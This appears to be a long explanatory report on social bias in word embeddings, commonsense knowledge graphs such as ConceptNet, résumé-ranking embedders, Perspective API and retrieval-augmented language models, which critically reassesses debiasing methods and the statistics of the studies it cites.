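In April 2017 Speer added a step based on hard debiasing, which removes the gender direction from words that should be neutral. For gender, the step used judgements that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers, according to ConceptNet's release post. The crowdworkers considered some distinctions appropriate, such as the one between "mother" and "father", and others inappropriate, such as the one between "homemaker" and "programmer".

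Speer had no such judgements for ethnicity or religion, and instead tried to make words for ethnic and religious groups uncorrelated with positive and negative words. If this works, "Mexican" and "Italian" seem equally pleasant, but each can stay close to words for its own food, language and history. A stereotype that isn't clearly positive or negative, such as one linking Asian people with mathematics, could remain.

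Speer tested the correction with ConceptNet's *bias.py*, on words that had not been used to make it. The program contains 38 pairs that crowdworkers considered stereotyped, such as "nanny" and "chauffeur", and measures how far the difference between the two words' vectors extends along a gender direction. Measured this way, gender bias fell almost to zero. But removing the gender direction from both words makes a score near zero almost inevitable, so the result mainly shows that these words were among those selected for correction. The nearest neighbours of "nanny" could still be words that were associated with women before the correction, a pattern Gonen and Goldberg later found in other debiased embeddings.

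For ethnicity, the program compares words for groups with 16 words such as "criminal", "lazy" and "genius". For each of the 16, it takes the highest similarity for any group and subtracts the average over all groups. Suppose three groups have similarities of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 with "criminal". Their average is zero, so the score is 0.4. If the similarities were 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, the score would be 0.2, although the gap between the highest and lowest groups is 0.6 in both cases. A prejudice against several groups can therefore look smaller than a prejudice against one.

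The score also can't realistically reach zero, because even random differences leave some group above the average. Speer expected to replace the scale, and concluded that the release had reduced the problem but not solved it.

The April release also contained a mistake that shows why a fairness score needs an accuracy score beside it. The English-only download had vectors attached to the wrong words, which made the file meaningless. The developers didn't notice because they tested the vectors in a different format. A bias test might well have rated the file as fair, since names with essentially random vectors would show no consistent difference between ethnic groups. Speer replaced the file with version 17.04b after users pointed out the problem.

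### The restaurant and name tests

Speer used the corrected file in a tutorial from July 2017, ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. It starts with the GloVe classifier behind the low score for Mexican food, which Speer built by taking the easiest option at each step. A word's score is ln(P(positive) / P(negative)), so zero is neutral, and a sentence's score is the average over its words. None of the steps mentions ethnicity, but the results depend on it:

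| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "this example is pretty cool" | 3.89 |
| "My name is Emily" | 2.23 |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 2.04 |
| "My name is Heather" | 1.40 |
| "My name is Yvette" | 0.98 |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 0.39 |
| "My name is Shaniqua" | −0.47 |
| "meh, this example sucks" | −1.18 |

Averaging over a sentence makes the differences between words look smaller than they are. The program splits "Let's" in two, so the restaurant sentence has six pieces, and only one of them changes. A gap of 1.65 in the average therefore means that the scores of "Italian" and "Mexican" differ by 6 × 1.65, or about 9.9. That is as large as the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "imaginary" (−3.0) in the same classifier. The sentence with the names has four pieces, so the scores of "Emily" and "Shaniqua" differ by 4 × 2.70, or about 10.8.

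Single names can be misleading, so Speer also scored lists of typically white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim names, 153 of which had GloVe vectors. An F-value compares the variation between the four groups with the variation within them. It would be about 1 if the groups differed only by chance. For 153 names in four groups, one can convert it into the share of all variation that the groups explain:

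share = 3F / (3F + 149)

| Vectors | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-value for names | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 21% |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 24% |
| Numberbatch 17.04b | 97.5% | 3.8 | 7% |

The shares for word2vec and Numberbatch are approximate, because they were calculated as if each vocabulary contained the same number of names. With Numberbatch, a name's group still matters, but much less. Chance alone would produce an F-value of 3.8 or higher only about 1.2% of the time.

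Some readers objected that nobody builds serious systems this way. In reply, Speer cited Perspective API, a tool from a Google offshoot that rates how toxic a comment is. In 2017 it gave "Hello, my name is Emily" a 4% chance of being toxic, but 21% when the name was "Shaniqua". Speer had assumed that the tool used word2vec and corrected this in 2018. The tool's developers attributed the higher scores for names such as "DeShawn" to how the system handled words outside its vocabulary. But all the typically white names were in the vocabulary, so even if this explanation is right, the system handled some groups' names worse than others'.

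### Is there really no trade-off?

Numberbatch was fairer and more accurate than GloVe, and Speer concluded that "there's no trade-off here." The comparison doesn't establish this, because Numberbatch differs from GloVe in much more than its debiasing. It also includes information from word2vec and ConceptNet, and ConceptNet's links between words with similar meanings may make it easier to tell positive words from negative ones. The test words may differ too, since the program drops any word an embedding lacks before choosing which words to test.

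A fair comparison would use Numberbatch with and without the debiasing step. In the April release post, Speer reported that debiasing lowered the overall result on tests of word meaning by about 1%, well within the margin of error. There may therefore have been a very small trade-off.

Speer didn't report sentiment test results both with and without debiasing, so debiasing could have raised or lowered the 97.5% score, or made no difference. The F-value of 3.8 for the names likewise reflects the combined effect of retrofitting, merging and debiasing, which the tutorial doesn't separate.

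Sweeney and Najafian independently tested ConceptNet's vectors, using a score that measures how unevenly a classifier assigns negative sentiment across groups. For national origin, the score was about 60 times lower than GloVe's and 19 times lower than word2vec's. For religion, it was 13 times lower than GloVe's but only 3.5 times lower than word2vec's. These ratios exaggerate the improvement because the score grows roughly with the square of the differences between groups. If the score is 60 times lower, the differences are perhaps eight times smaller, and if it is 3.5 times lower, they are about half as large.

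Sweeney and Najafian credit the mixture of curated sources behind the vectors, not the debiasing, but they didn't test the two separately. The debiasing targets sentiment, which is also what their score measures, so it probably helped. Among the older embeddings, word2vec did worst on Speer's test of names, while GloVe did worst on Sweeney and Najafian's test of nationalities and religions.

Speer later became more cautious. In a post for Luminoso, Speer worried that the tutorial had given readers too satisfying a conclusion and called the term "de-biasing" somewhat overpromising. Even if the vectors are no longer an obvious source of prejudice, a system can still learn it from other data. The developers kept the debiasing step in the 2019 version of Numberbatch, but in ConceptNet's announcement, Speer agreed that algorithmic debiasing was not enough and told users to test their own systems'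 outputs.

### Deleting statements from the graph

Correcting the vectors does not change the graph, which people can also read and use directly. In July 2017, the developers removed some harmful statements from version 5.5.5, which they blamed on "disruptive or confused" contributors to Open Mind Common Sense. According to ConceptNet's changelog, earlier filters had caught some of these statements, but changes to how the graph represents terms stopped those filters from working.

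A change in version 5.5 is the likely cause. Until then, ConceptNet reduced English words to their base forms, so it stored "United States" as "unite state" and treated "driving" and "drive" as the same term. Version 5.5 kept each form as a separate term. A filter for "brain wash", for example, would no longer have matched "brain washing", so the filtered statements would have come back without anyone adding them again.

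The developers did not say how many statements they removed in 2017, but they said the release's fixes affected only a small number of links. Version 5.7, which Speer (2021) dates to April 2019, still contained the triples that Mehrabi and colleagues quote in their audit, including (church, UsedFor, brain washing) and an obscene one about ladies.

Searching for suspicious words would have missed most of the rest. Mehrabi and colleagues tried this with word lists from two text-analysis tools, on ConceptNet statements that crowdworkers had labelled. The method found only 10.5% of the statements the crowdworkers considered prejudiced, and 53% of the statements it flagged were not among them. A statement can be prejudiced without containing any word that looks offensive on its own.

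### Keeping only the neutral triples

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a much stricter filter, which kept only the ConceptNet triples that both the sentiment and regard classifiers from their audit labelled neutral. They then retrained COMeT, the language model that generates new triples in ConceptNet's style, on the remaining triples.

| Share of generated statements | Original COMeT | Retrained COMeT |
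|---|---|---|
| Neutral according to the sentiment classifier | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral according to the regard classifier | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

The classifiers detected almost no change, even though the researchers had used the same classifiers to choose the training data. Human raters found a larger improvement in neutrality, but they also judged fewer of the statements valid. If each human figure is based on about 1,000 statements, chance could produce a difference of about four points. The 4.7-point gain in neutrality is only just larger than that, and the 5.9-point loss in validity is somewhat more certain.

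Mehrabi and colleagues don't explain the drop in quality, but the filter is a likely cause. Much of common sense is about what is good, dangerous or painful. As they describe it, the filter covered ConceptNet's triples in general, not only those about social groups, so it would tend to delete (war, Causes, death) along with (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). Training on the filtered triples gives a model fewer examples of what wars cause or why people avoid fires.

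Even among statements about groups, many deletions would be mistakes. In the labelled ConceptNet sample, people agreed with only 38% of the regard classifier's favouritism labels, which were about as unreliable as its prejudice labels. Because the filter deletes a triple if either classifier flags it, it combines the mistakes of both. It can delete medical facts like the one about cervical cancer, and it can also delete a statement that firefighters save lives, because that sounds like praise.

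The filter also leaves in some prejudiced and flattering statements. The sentiment classifier would catch some that the regard classifier missed, but up to 30% of the prejudiced statements in the sample and up to 56% of the flattering ones could remain.

Part of the gain in neutrality may be a side effect of the lower quality. COMeT has to produce ten answers to every question, whether or not it has learned anything relevant. A nonsensical answer is less likely to insult or flatter anyone, so raters would tend to call it neutral. We can't tell from the published averages how many of the additional neutral statements were also valid.

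Filters for language model training text can also harm the groups they are meant to protect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared seven filtering strategies on samples from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The strategies had a systematic negative effect on women and differed widely in the kinds of harmful content they removed. The study didn't test knowledge graphs, but it is another reason to check whose statements a filter deletes before using it on a knowledge graph.

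### Recording stereotypes as stereotypes

Deleting a stereotype also removes information that a program could use to recognise it. Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) instead built *StereoKG*, a graph of stereotypes and cultural knowledge about five religious groups, including atheists, and five nationalities.

They searched Reddit and Twitter for questions beginning with patterns such as "Why are [group]" or "Why don't [group]", and for statements of the form "[group] are so...". These questions are useful because they take a belief for granted. For example, asking why the French are so proud assumes that they are. The search produced 11,259 questions and statements. A program turned the questions into statements, grouped similar ones and extracted triples, which gave a graph of 4,722 entries. Of these, 1,071 were about Americans but only 43 were about Jewish people.

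Three students from different cultural backgrounds rated 100 entries. An entry counted as successful if it was coherent, complete and recognisable as a stereotype or a piece of cultural knowledge. Of the entries based on several similar posts, 59.2% succeeded, compared with 44.0% of those based on a single post. The raters were also more likely to have already heard the entries based on several posts (29% against 13%). Repetition therefore helps to separate a widespread belief from one person's remark, a distinction that ConceptNet failed to make for the complaint about grandmothers and their prayer emails.

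But StereoKG doesn't separate beliefs from facts. Deshpande and colleagues treat stereotypes and cultural knowledge as interchangeable because people disagree about where the line between them falls. An entry about a religious custom therefore has the same form as one calling a nation elitist. A person who knows the graph's source can allow for this, but a program that reads only the triples can't.

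The researchers then trained language models further on this material and tested how well the models could fill in a missing word. For a model already trained on tweets, the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 49%. Deshpande and colleagues call this greater cultural awareness, and the description fits a question about Americans and healthcare. But a model can also score better on some items by learning a prejudice. One test sentence was "Chinese toilets are dirty", with the last word hidden, and a retrained model's first suggestion was "disgusting".

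The extra training made little difference to detecting hate speech, the task the researchers had in mind. On a set of tweets, the best version scored 71.2 out of 100, compared with 70.5 without StereoKG. Only nine of the tweets set aside for testing and tuning contained a relevant stereotype or piece of cultural knowledge, too few to show whether the graph helps with such tweets.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) marks stereotypes more clearly. It uses a graph of about 1,200 hand-picked triples to make the output of image generators fairer. One of the graph's relations is "stereotyped_as", so an entry such as (nurse, stereotyped_as, female) would describe what people believe about nurses without asserting that it is true. The graph also contains "counter_stereotype" triples that assert the opposite of each stereotype. These need careful handling, because a program that replaced "nurses are women" with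 "nurses are men" would only exchange one generalisation for another.

*Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in language models, avoids that problem. A language model turns examples from two existing datasets into short records that name a group, a stereotype and a subject area, then writes a fair counterpart for each. For the claim that women lack technical competence, for instance, the counterpart defines technical competence in terms of individual skills rather than describing women as more competent than men.

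*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) uses triples that encode stereotypes instead of facts to find where a language model stores stereotypes. All of these collections are separate from ConceptNet, and nobody seems to have used one to relabel the stereotypes already in it, so ConceptNet still presents beliefs and facts in the same format.

### Correcting the vectors during training

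Another option is to leave the triples unchanged and change what a model learns from them. Fisher and colleagues warned in 2019 that developers were starting to feed knowledge graph embeddings into language models, which could spread a graph's biases to every task those models perform.

In 2020, Joseph Fisher and colleagues published a method that corrects the vectors during training by adding a penalty when a person's vector reveals a sensitive attribute such as gender. In a simple model like TransE, this would push the person's scores for "male" and "female" towards each other while the model still learns the other facts in the graph. The method then restores the attribute for relations that need it. For example, a genealogy program may have to distinguish a mother from a father, while a program that predicts professions should not use gender. The researchers reported that training took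 only slightly longer and that the vectors predicted missing facts almost as accurately as before.

This preserves more information than deleting triples, because it changes only the vectors and leaves the graph intact. But anyone who reads the graph directly still sees the original statements, without the warning that a "stereotyped_as" label would give. Even if one predictor can't recover gender from the vectors, another may still be able to, as the later work on concept erasure found for word embeddings.

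The method suits Wikidata better than ConceptNet. Wikidata has entries for individual people and usually records their gender, so the training program can check whether gender can be predicted from a person's vector. ConceptNet mostly has entries for words such as "nurse", which have no recorded gender. A correction for ConceptNet would have to use lists of gendered words, as the methods for word embeddings do.

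Someone also has to decide which attributes to hide and which relations may use them. Keidar and colleagues point out that people who choose by hand can be biased themselves, but even with their automatic search for biased relations, people still have to decide whether to correct each one.

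## Do less stereotyped embeddings make fairer systems?

Less stereotyped embeddings sometimes make a system fairer, but a lower bias score doesn't guarantee it. Stereotypes in an embedding may harm people through a finished system, such as a program that ranks job applicants. In tests, changing only the name on a résumé can change its rank, although different embedders favour different groups. Correcting the embedding may achieve little if engineers train a classifier on top of it, because the classifier can learn the same association from its own training examples. Changing the embedder has a more direct effect in a search system, where the embedder itself selects the documents.

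An intrinsic measure, such as WEAT, scores the embedding itself. An extrinsic measure scores what a system does with the embedding, such as which candidates it shortlists.

### Ranking résumés by name

An employer can use an embedder to shortlist applicants without training a model. A program turns the job description and each résumé into vectors, then keeps the résumés with the highest cosine similarity to the description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this method with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They used three embedders derived from the language model Mistral-7B, which were among the best open ones at the time.

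They put a name at the top of each résumé, choosing from 120 first names. The surname was always Williams, because about as many Black as White Americans have it. The same résumé therefore competed against copies of itself with other names. For each job description, the researchers took the top 10% of the pool and used a chi-square test to check whether each group's share differed from an equal one by more than chance would explain. Three embedders and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison:

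| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male / female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

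(The 8.6% must be slightly off, since two tests out of 27 would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%.)

These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. White names had a detectable advantage in 85.1% of tests, but even a modest advantage is detectable when each test covers at least 160 selected résumés. The test also treats every selected résumé as separate evidence, although the same names recur across them. A few unusually favoured names could therefore produce a significant result for a whole group.

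The choice of names mattered even more. Wilson and Caliskan picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with the embedders favouring Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The main result therefore depends at least partly on how common the names are. An applicant who misses an interview because of a rare name is still harmed, but the cause matters for correcting the embedder, because removing information about race would not necessarily remove a preference for familiar names.

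### A later test with other embedders

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied Wilson and Caliskan's measure to four commercial embedders, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 400 first names, 1,700 résumés and 154 job postings. All four embedders selected groups unequally, but they didn't all favour the same group. With Cohere's embedder, White women were the largest group in the top 10% for 48% of job postings, and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's, White men were the largest group for 73% and White women for 5%.

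The number of significant differences depended heavily on how the researchers grouped the data. On average, 3.7% of individual job postings showed a significant difference, but the figure rose to 30.7% when the researchers combined the postings for each occupation. Combining them gave the test more data with which to detect small differences, but did not make the embedders more biased. Wilson and Caliskan also ran one test per occupation, which may partly explain their high percentages.

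Seshadri and colleagues then ran a test closer to an applicant's experience. They changed the name on each of the five highest-ranked résumés for a job to one associated with another gender or race, and on average 46% of those résumés dropped out of the top five.

However, about as many dropped out when the new name came from the same group as the old one. Mistral's embedder excluded 73% of its top five when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces. Résumés for the same job probably have such similar scores that a tiny change can move one past many others. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, even belonging to the right occupation raised a résumé's cosine similarity by only about 0.04.

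Much of the 46% therefore reflects general instability. A difference between the two directions of a name swap is better evidence of bias, because instability alone should affect both about equally. With Mistral's embedder, 63% of the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, but only 28% when a woman's became a man's. The other three embedders were more sensitive to changes from female to male names, which suggests that they favoured women. Those three also dropped more résumés when a White name became a Black one than the other way round.

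Chat models that give a yes-or-no verdict on each résumé show yet another pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen of them for gender bias. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, significantly favoured men, by 1.9 percentage points, and it was also the only one that favoured White applicants. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. The direction of bias in one hiring tool therefore doesn't reliably predict the direction in another.

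### An embedder made for job matching

General embedders learn from all kinds of text, so further training on job data might make them focus on skills and weaken their gender stereotypes. De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte tested this in *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) on a model they had built to match job titles with skills. They had trained MPNet, a general model, on about 104,000 US job advertisements from 2023, plus job titles and sentences written by a language model.

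They used a version of WEAT that compares sentences. The target sentences mentioned women or men, as in "The girls are there", and the attributes were real job titles from engineering and the arts. The effect size rose from 1.16 for MPNet to 1.57 after the training on job data. On a standard test of career and family words, the effect size barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.392.

The new model's more complicated way of comparing texts than MPNet's doesn't explain the rise, because a variant that used ordinary cosine similarity scored 1.51. The rise is still hard to interpret, because a WEAT effect size can increase when differences become more uniform, even if they don't become larger. Training on job data did not remove the association, but we can't conclude that it made the association a third stronger.

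De Lange and colleagues also point out that their test doesn't measure effects on hiring or matching. One of the model's main uses is finding the skills that belong to a job title. If neither the title nor the skills refer to gender, a link between "girls" and "sculptor" may never affect the result. It could matter more if a company used the same model on whole résumés.

### What happened with Perspective API?

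Perspective API is the toxicity rater that gave a greeting from "Shaniqua" a higher score than the same greeting from "Emily". Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and websites used it to moderate discussions. When Speer tested it in August of that year, names were not the only problem. ConceptNet's blog also published these scores:

| Sentence | Rated likelihood of being toxic |
|---|---|
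| "Let's go get Italian food" | 9% |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 29% |
| "Christianity is a major world religion" | 37% |
| "Islam is a major world religion" | 66% |

Speer presented the scores as evidence that word2vec's biases had reached a real product. After learning that Perspective was not built on word2vec, Speer argued in an update on ConceptNet's blog that Perspective had learned the same biases anyway. Perspective's developers denied any inherent bias against non-white names and blamed the scores on gaps in the system's vocabulary.

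This explanation might account for the names, but probably not for the sentences about food and religion, because a system trained on online comments would almost certainly have "Mexican" and "Islam" in its vocabulary.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* gives a more convincing explanation for words that name social groups. After users reported that Perspective flagged harmless comments containing such words, a second audit of the training data found that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labelled "toxic". A classifier trained on those examples can learn that "Islam" predicts toxicity, even if it starts from an embedding with no such association. The episode is good evidence that a finished system can treat groups unequally, but it does little to show that a word embedding was the cause.

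*A New Generation of Perspective API* describes a later version of Perspective that worked directly with characters. It had no fixed vocabulary from which a name could be missing. That would solve the problem the developers had described, but it would not correct a problem in the labels.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) collects studies showing that, over the years, Perspective wrongly flagged African American English and reclaimed slurs while missing hate against marginalised groups. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Developers of language models also used it to filter their training text and then to grade the finished models. If Perspective wrongly removed a group's way of writing from the training text, grading the model with Perspective was unlikely to reveal the mistake.

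Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Researchers already cannot check Speer's original scores, because Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without publishing version numbers. When other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known collection of prompts, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can still study the service after it closes.

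### Does correcting the embedding help?

The most direct test is to make embeddings more or less biased, build a system on each and measure the systems' bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, the study that criticised the use of WEAT to predict harm. They tested systems for detecting hate speech and for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation between WEAT scores and the systems' bias that held reliably for every task and language.

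In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and colleagues reduced bias in a language model before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular task. On two classification tasks, this did little to reduce discriminatory behaviour after fine-tuning. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining differences better than the model's original bias did.

A little algebra shows how an embedding's score and a system's behaviour can come apart. Suppose a system gives each text the score w · x, where x is the text's vector and w is a list of weights learned from training examples. Let δ be the average vector for texts about men minus the average vector for texts about women. The average scores of the two groups then differ by

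system gap = w · δ

Now apply WEAT to the same texts, with a as the average vector of career words and b as the average vector of family words. If all vectors start with length 1, the top line of the effect size is

WEAT gap = (a − b) · δ

The WEAT formula multiplies δ by a − b, the difference between two word lists, while the system formula multiplies it by w, the weights from the task. If δ = (0.2, 0.1), a − b = (0.5, −1) and w = (1, 1), the WEAT gap is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 and the system gap is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The system therefore scores men higher even though the embedding passes the test.

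This example combines two reasons why the link can fail. First, WEAT measures associations with career and family words, which may have little to do with the task. A hate speech detector, for example, could treat women and men differently without using that association. Second, training fits w to the task's examples. If those examples come from an employer who favoured men, a w that uses δ will fit them better than one that doesn't.

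LEACE would make δ zero by giving both groups the same average vector, so the system gap would also be zero for any w. But this holds only for linear systems with fixed vectors. Fine-tuning usually changes the vectors, so it can bring the difference back. Even when average scores are equal, a system can make more mistakes about one group than the other.

Current embeddings give a classifier plenty of information about gender. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to embed admissions applicants' résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts. A linear model could predict an applicant's gender from the vectors almost perfectly. Given one man and one woman at random, it would tell which was which 99.6% of the time. The paper concludes that a model trained on biased admissions scores is likely to inherit the bias.

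Deleting names and pronouns from the text removes only the most obvious clues to gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite earlier work that found words such as "cared" and "volunteered" more often in women's résumés, and words such as "repaired" and "competed" more often in men's. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tested nine embedders on biographies and found that the vectors still contained some gender information after the researchers had removed explicit references to gender.

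The same study also tested correcting the system while it learned its task. In adversarial training, one part of a system learns to predict gender from the vectors, and the rest learns to score applicants while making that prediction harder. This made the scores fairer for all nine embedders on the original biographies, but the benefit varied on the biographies without gender words. One advantage of correcting at this stage is that the task's examples have less chance to bring gender back, because the system learns to suppress it while learning from them.

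### When the embedder chooses the documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers a question using documents that an embedder has found. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing the embedder changes the bias of the answers.

They wrote questions that have correct answers of either gender, such as who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records. For each question, the embedder retrieved one document and the language model named one person. The researchers measured bias as

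b = (share about women) − (share about men)

A value of −1 means every document or answer is about a man, 1 means every one is about a woman, and 0 means the two are balanced. A second set of questions measured political leaning in the same way, with liberal views at −1 and conservative views at 1.

The original embedder, GTE-base, had a gender bias of −0.25 on the test questions. Without any documents, the six language models' bias ranged from −0.51 to −0.67, meaning they named men far more often than women. Kim and colleagues then trained 120 versions of the embedder, half to retrieve more documents about women and half to retrieve more documents with conservative views. From each half, they chose 20 versions that covered the full range of bias and connected each one to all six language models.

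In each case, the bias of the answers followed roughly a straight line:

R = s × E + L + ε

R is the bias of the whole system, E is the bias of the embedder, and L is the bias of the language model alone. The number s measures how strongly the embedder affects the answers, and ε covers other influences, such as the quality of the documents.

With Llama 405B, the largest of the six, the original embedder gave a system bias of −0.64. The answers were balanced when the embedder's bias was 0.32, which meant retrieving noticeably more documents about women than about men. A straight line through these two points has a slope of about 1.1 and gives a system bias of about −0.36 for a neutral embedder. If every answer names one person, 68% of the answers would still name men. The language model adds its own bias, so a neutral embedder doesn't produce a neutral system. An embedder with the opposite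 bias can cancel that bias, even though this embedder has 109 million parameters and the language model has 405 billion.

The correction had little effect on accuracy. On a standard set of search tasks, the embedders that balanced the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, compared with 0.526 for the original. Political leaning was harder to control, because the answers depended less on the retrieved document. The embedder that best balanced Mistral's answers had a strong conservative bias of 0.53, while the best one for Gemma 27B leaned slightly liberal. No embedder could balance the answers of some other language models. Someone who replaces the language model may therefore have to adjust the embedder again.

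Balanced answers can still be stereotyped. Because b is an average over all questions, a system that named men for every question about sport and women for every question about nursing could score zero. Kim and colleagues' method corrects the imbalance in how often women and men appear, which is a real representational harm, but it doesn't necessarily correct what the system associates them with.

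### Why do the studies disagree?

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies measured different things. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT, which scores associations between words, with the behaviour of classifiers. Kim and colleagues measured the embedder's bias by the documents it retrieved for the same questions the system then answered. Retrieved documents are much more closely related to the system's answers than WEAT scores are to classifier behaviour, so the strong link Kim and colleagues found is less surprising. That link doesn't show that lowering an embedder's WEAT score would have balanced the answers.

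The systems also differed in when they were trained. The classification studies changed the embedding before training on task examples, so that training could restore the association. In Kim and colleagues' systems, the language model stayed fixed, so nothing could undo the change.

On this account, ranking résumés by cosine similarity should resemble retrieval, because no classifier comes between the embedder and the shortlist. Correcting the embedder could then change the ranking directly. But Wilson and Caliskan, and Seshadri and colleagues, only audited existing embedders, so their studies don't show whether a corrected one would rank résumés more fairly. The correction would also have to target the ranking itself, because an embedder could pass a test about career and family words and still rank résumés with familiar names higher.

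### Stereotypes in the documents themselves

Even a perfectly corrected embedder can retrieve a prejudiced document if the collection contains one. For *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) compiled 64,142 short documents from datasets of stereotypes. Each stereotype, such as "women don't know how to drive", had an opposite, such as "men don't know how to drive", so they could give a language model only stereotypes, only their opposites or a mixture.

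They tested 16 language models with questions that had no clear answer. In one example, a man and a woman were late for a meeting, and the question was which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is "unknown". The score is

100 × (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all ambiguous questions

These are some of the results for gender, with ten retrieved documents per question:

| Language model | No documents | Stereotypes | Mixture | Opposites |
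|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the increase was clearly larger than chance would explain. Qwen2.5-72B Instruct had almost no measurable bias without documents, so testing it only that way would have missed the problem. The paper reports that the opposite documents lowered every model's score, but its figures show small increases for three models, including o4-mini. Documents about gender may make some models more willing to guess instead of answering "unknown". For Mistral, the opposite documents mainly replaced one prejudice with another.

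The documents had much less influence when the question included enough information to answer it. The test is also harsher than normal use, since few real collections consist entirely of statements about social groups. But it resembles what could happen if a program looked up "lawyer" in a commonsense knowledge graph and put the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) into a language model's prompt, as ConceptBot does with triples about objects.

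Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of finding the documents. The search method mattered less than what the documents contained, and keyword search tended to be more sensitive to social bias than search with embeddings. A search method that uses no embeddings can therefore pass on the same stereotypes. Telling the language model in its prompt to avoid bias was less effective than training it to prefer unbiased answers, because the prompt also contained the prejudiced documents.

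## Do today's language models hold the same associations?

Language models released up to 2025 make many of the same stereotyped associations as older word embeddings, even if they reject the stereotypes when asked directly. In some experiments, they also assign jobs and tasks to people in stereotyped ways. It is less clear how associations inside a model lead to those choices. In published tests, deleting a direction, the standard correction for word embeddings, has had little effect on most of the larger models.

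### What carries over from word embeddings

A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words. If writers refer to nurses as "she" more often than "he", the model predicts better when it gives "she" a higher probability after "the nurse said that". Word2vec learns the same imbalance, so language models very likely do too.

Language models also have a gender direction. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) searched for this direction in four open models from 2024, using Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 method. They used nine of the ten original word pairs, leaving out Mary and John because they wanted to study names. For each word, they averaged the vectors from 6,000 Wikipedia sentences. The first principal component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variance in the pair differences, well above the about 11%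 that unrelated pairs would give but below the 60.5% for word2vec.

This one direction contained most of the vectors' information about the gender of first names. A simple classifier that used only a name's position along it told mostly female names from mostly male ones with 68% to 81% accuracy, depending on the model. With the whole vector, accuracy was 66% to 77%.

Unlike a static embedding, a language model can give "nurse" a different vector in each sentence, so "he is a nurse" could in principle cancel the word's usual association with women. Developers also train most chat models further after they have learned from text, partly to discourage prejudiced answers. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences such as "We are ...". Nearly all the models without this further training favoured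 their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with it did.

Later training may change a model's answers to questions about stereotypes without changing the choices it makes. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed that women are bad at managing people, yet it tended to choose a man over a woman to lead a management workshop. A model can also contain an association that has no effect on its answers, so finding one in its vectors doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change something, such as the name in a prompt or a direction inside the model, and see whether the answer changes.

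### Association tests in a prompt

WEAT compares vectors, but outsiders often can't see the vectors inside commercial chat models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the test into a prompt. It gives a model two names, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of words like "wedding" and "office". The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

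(share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype) − 1

The score ranges from −1, when every match goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every match follows it. In one response, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It assigned five of the seven arts and humanities subjects to "girl" and five of the seven sciences to "boy", so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another response, it matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gives a score of 1.

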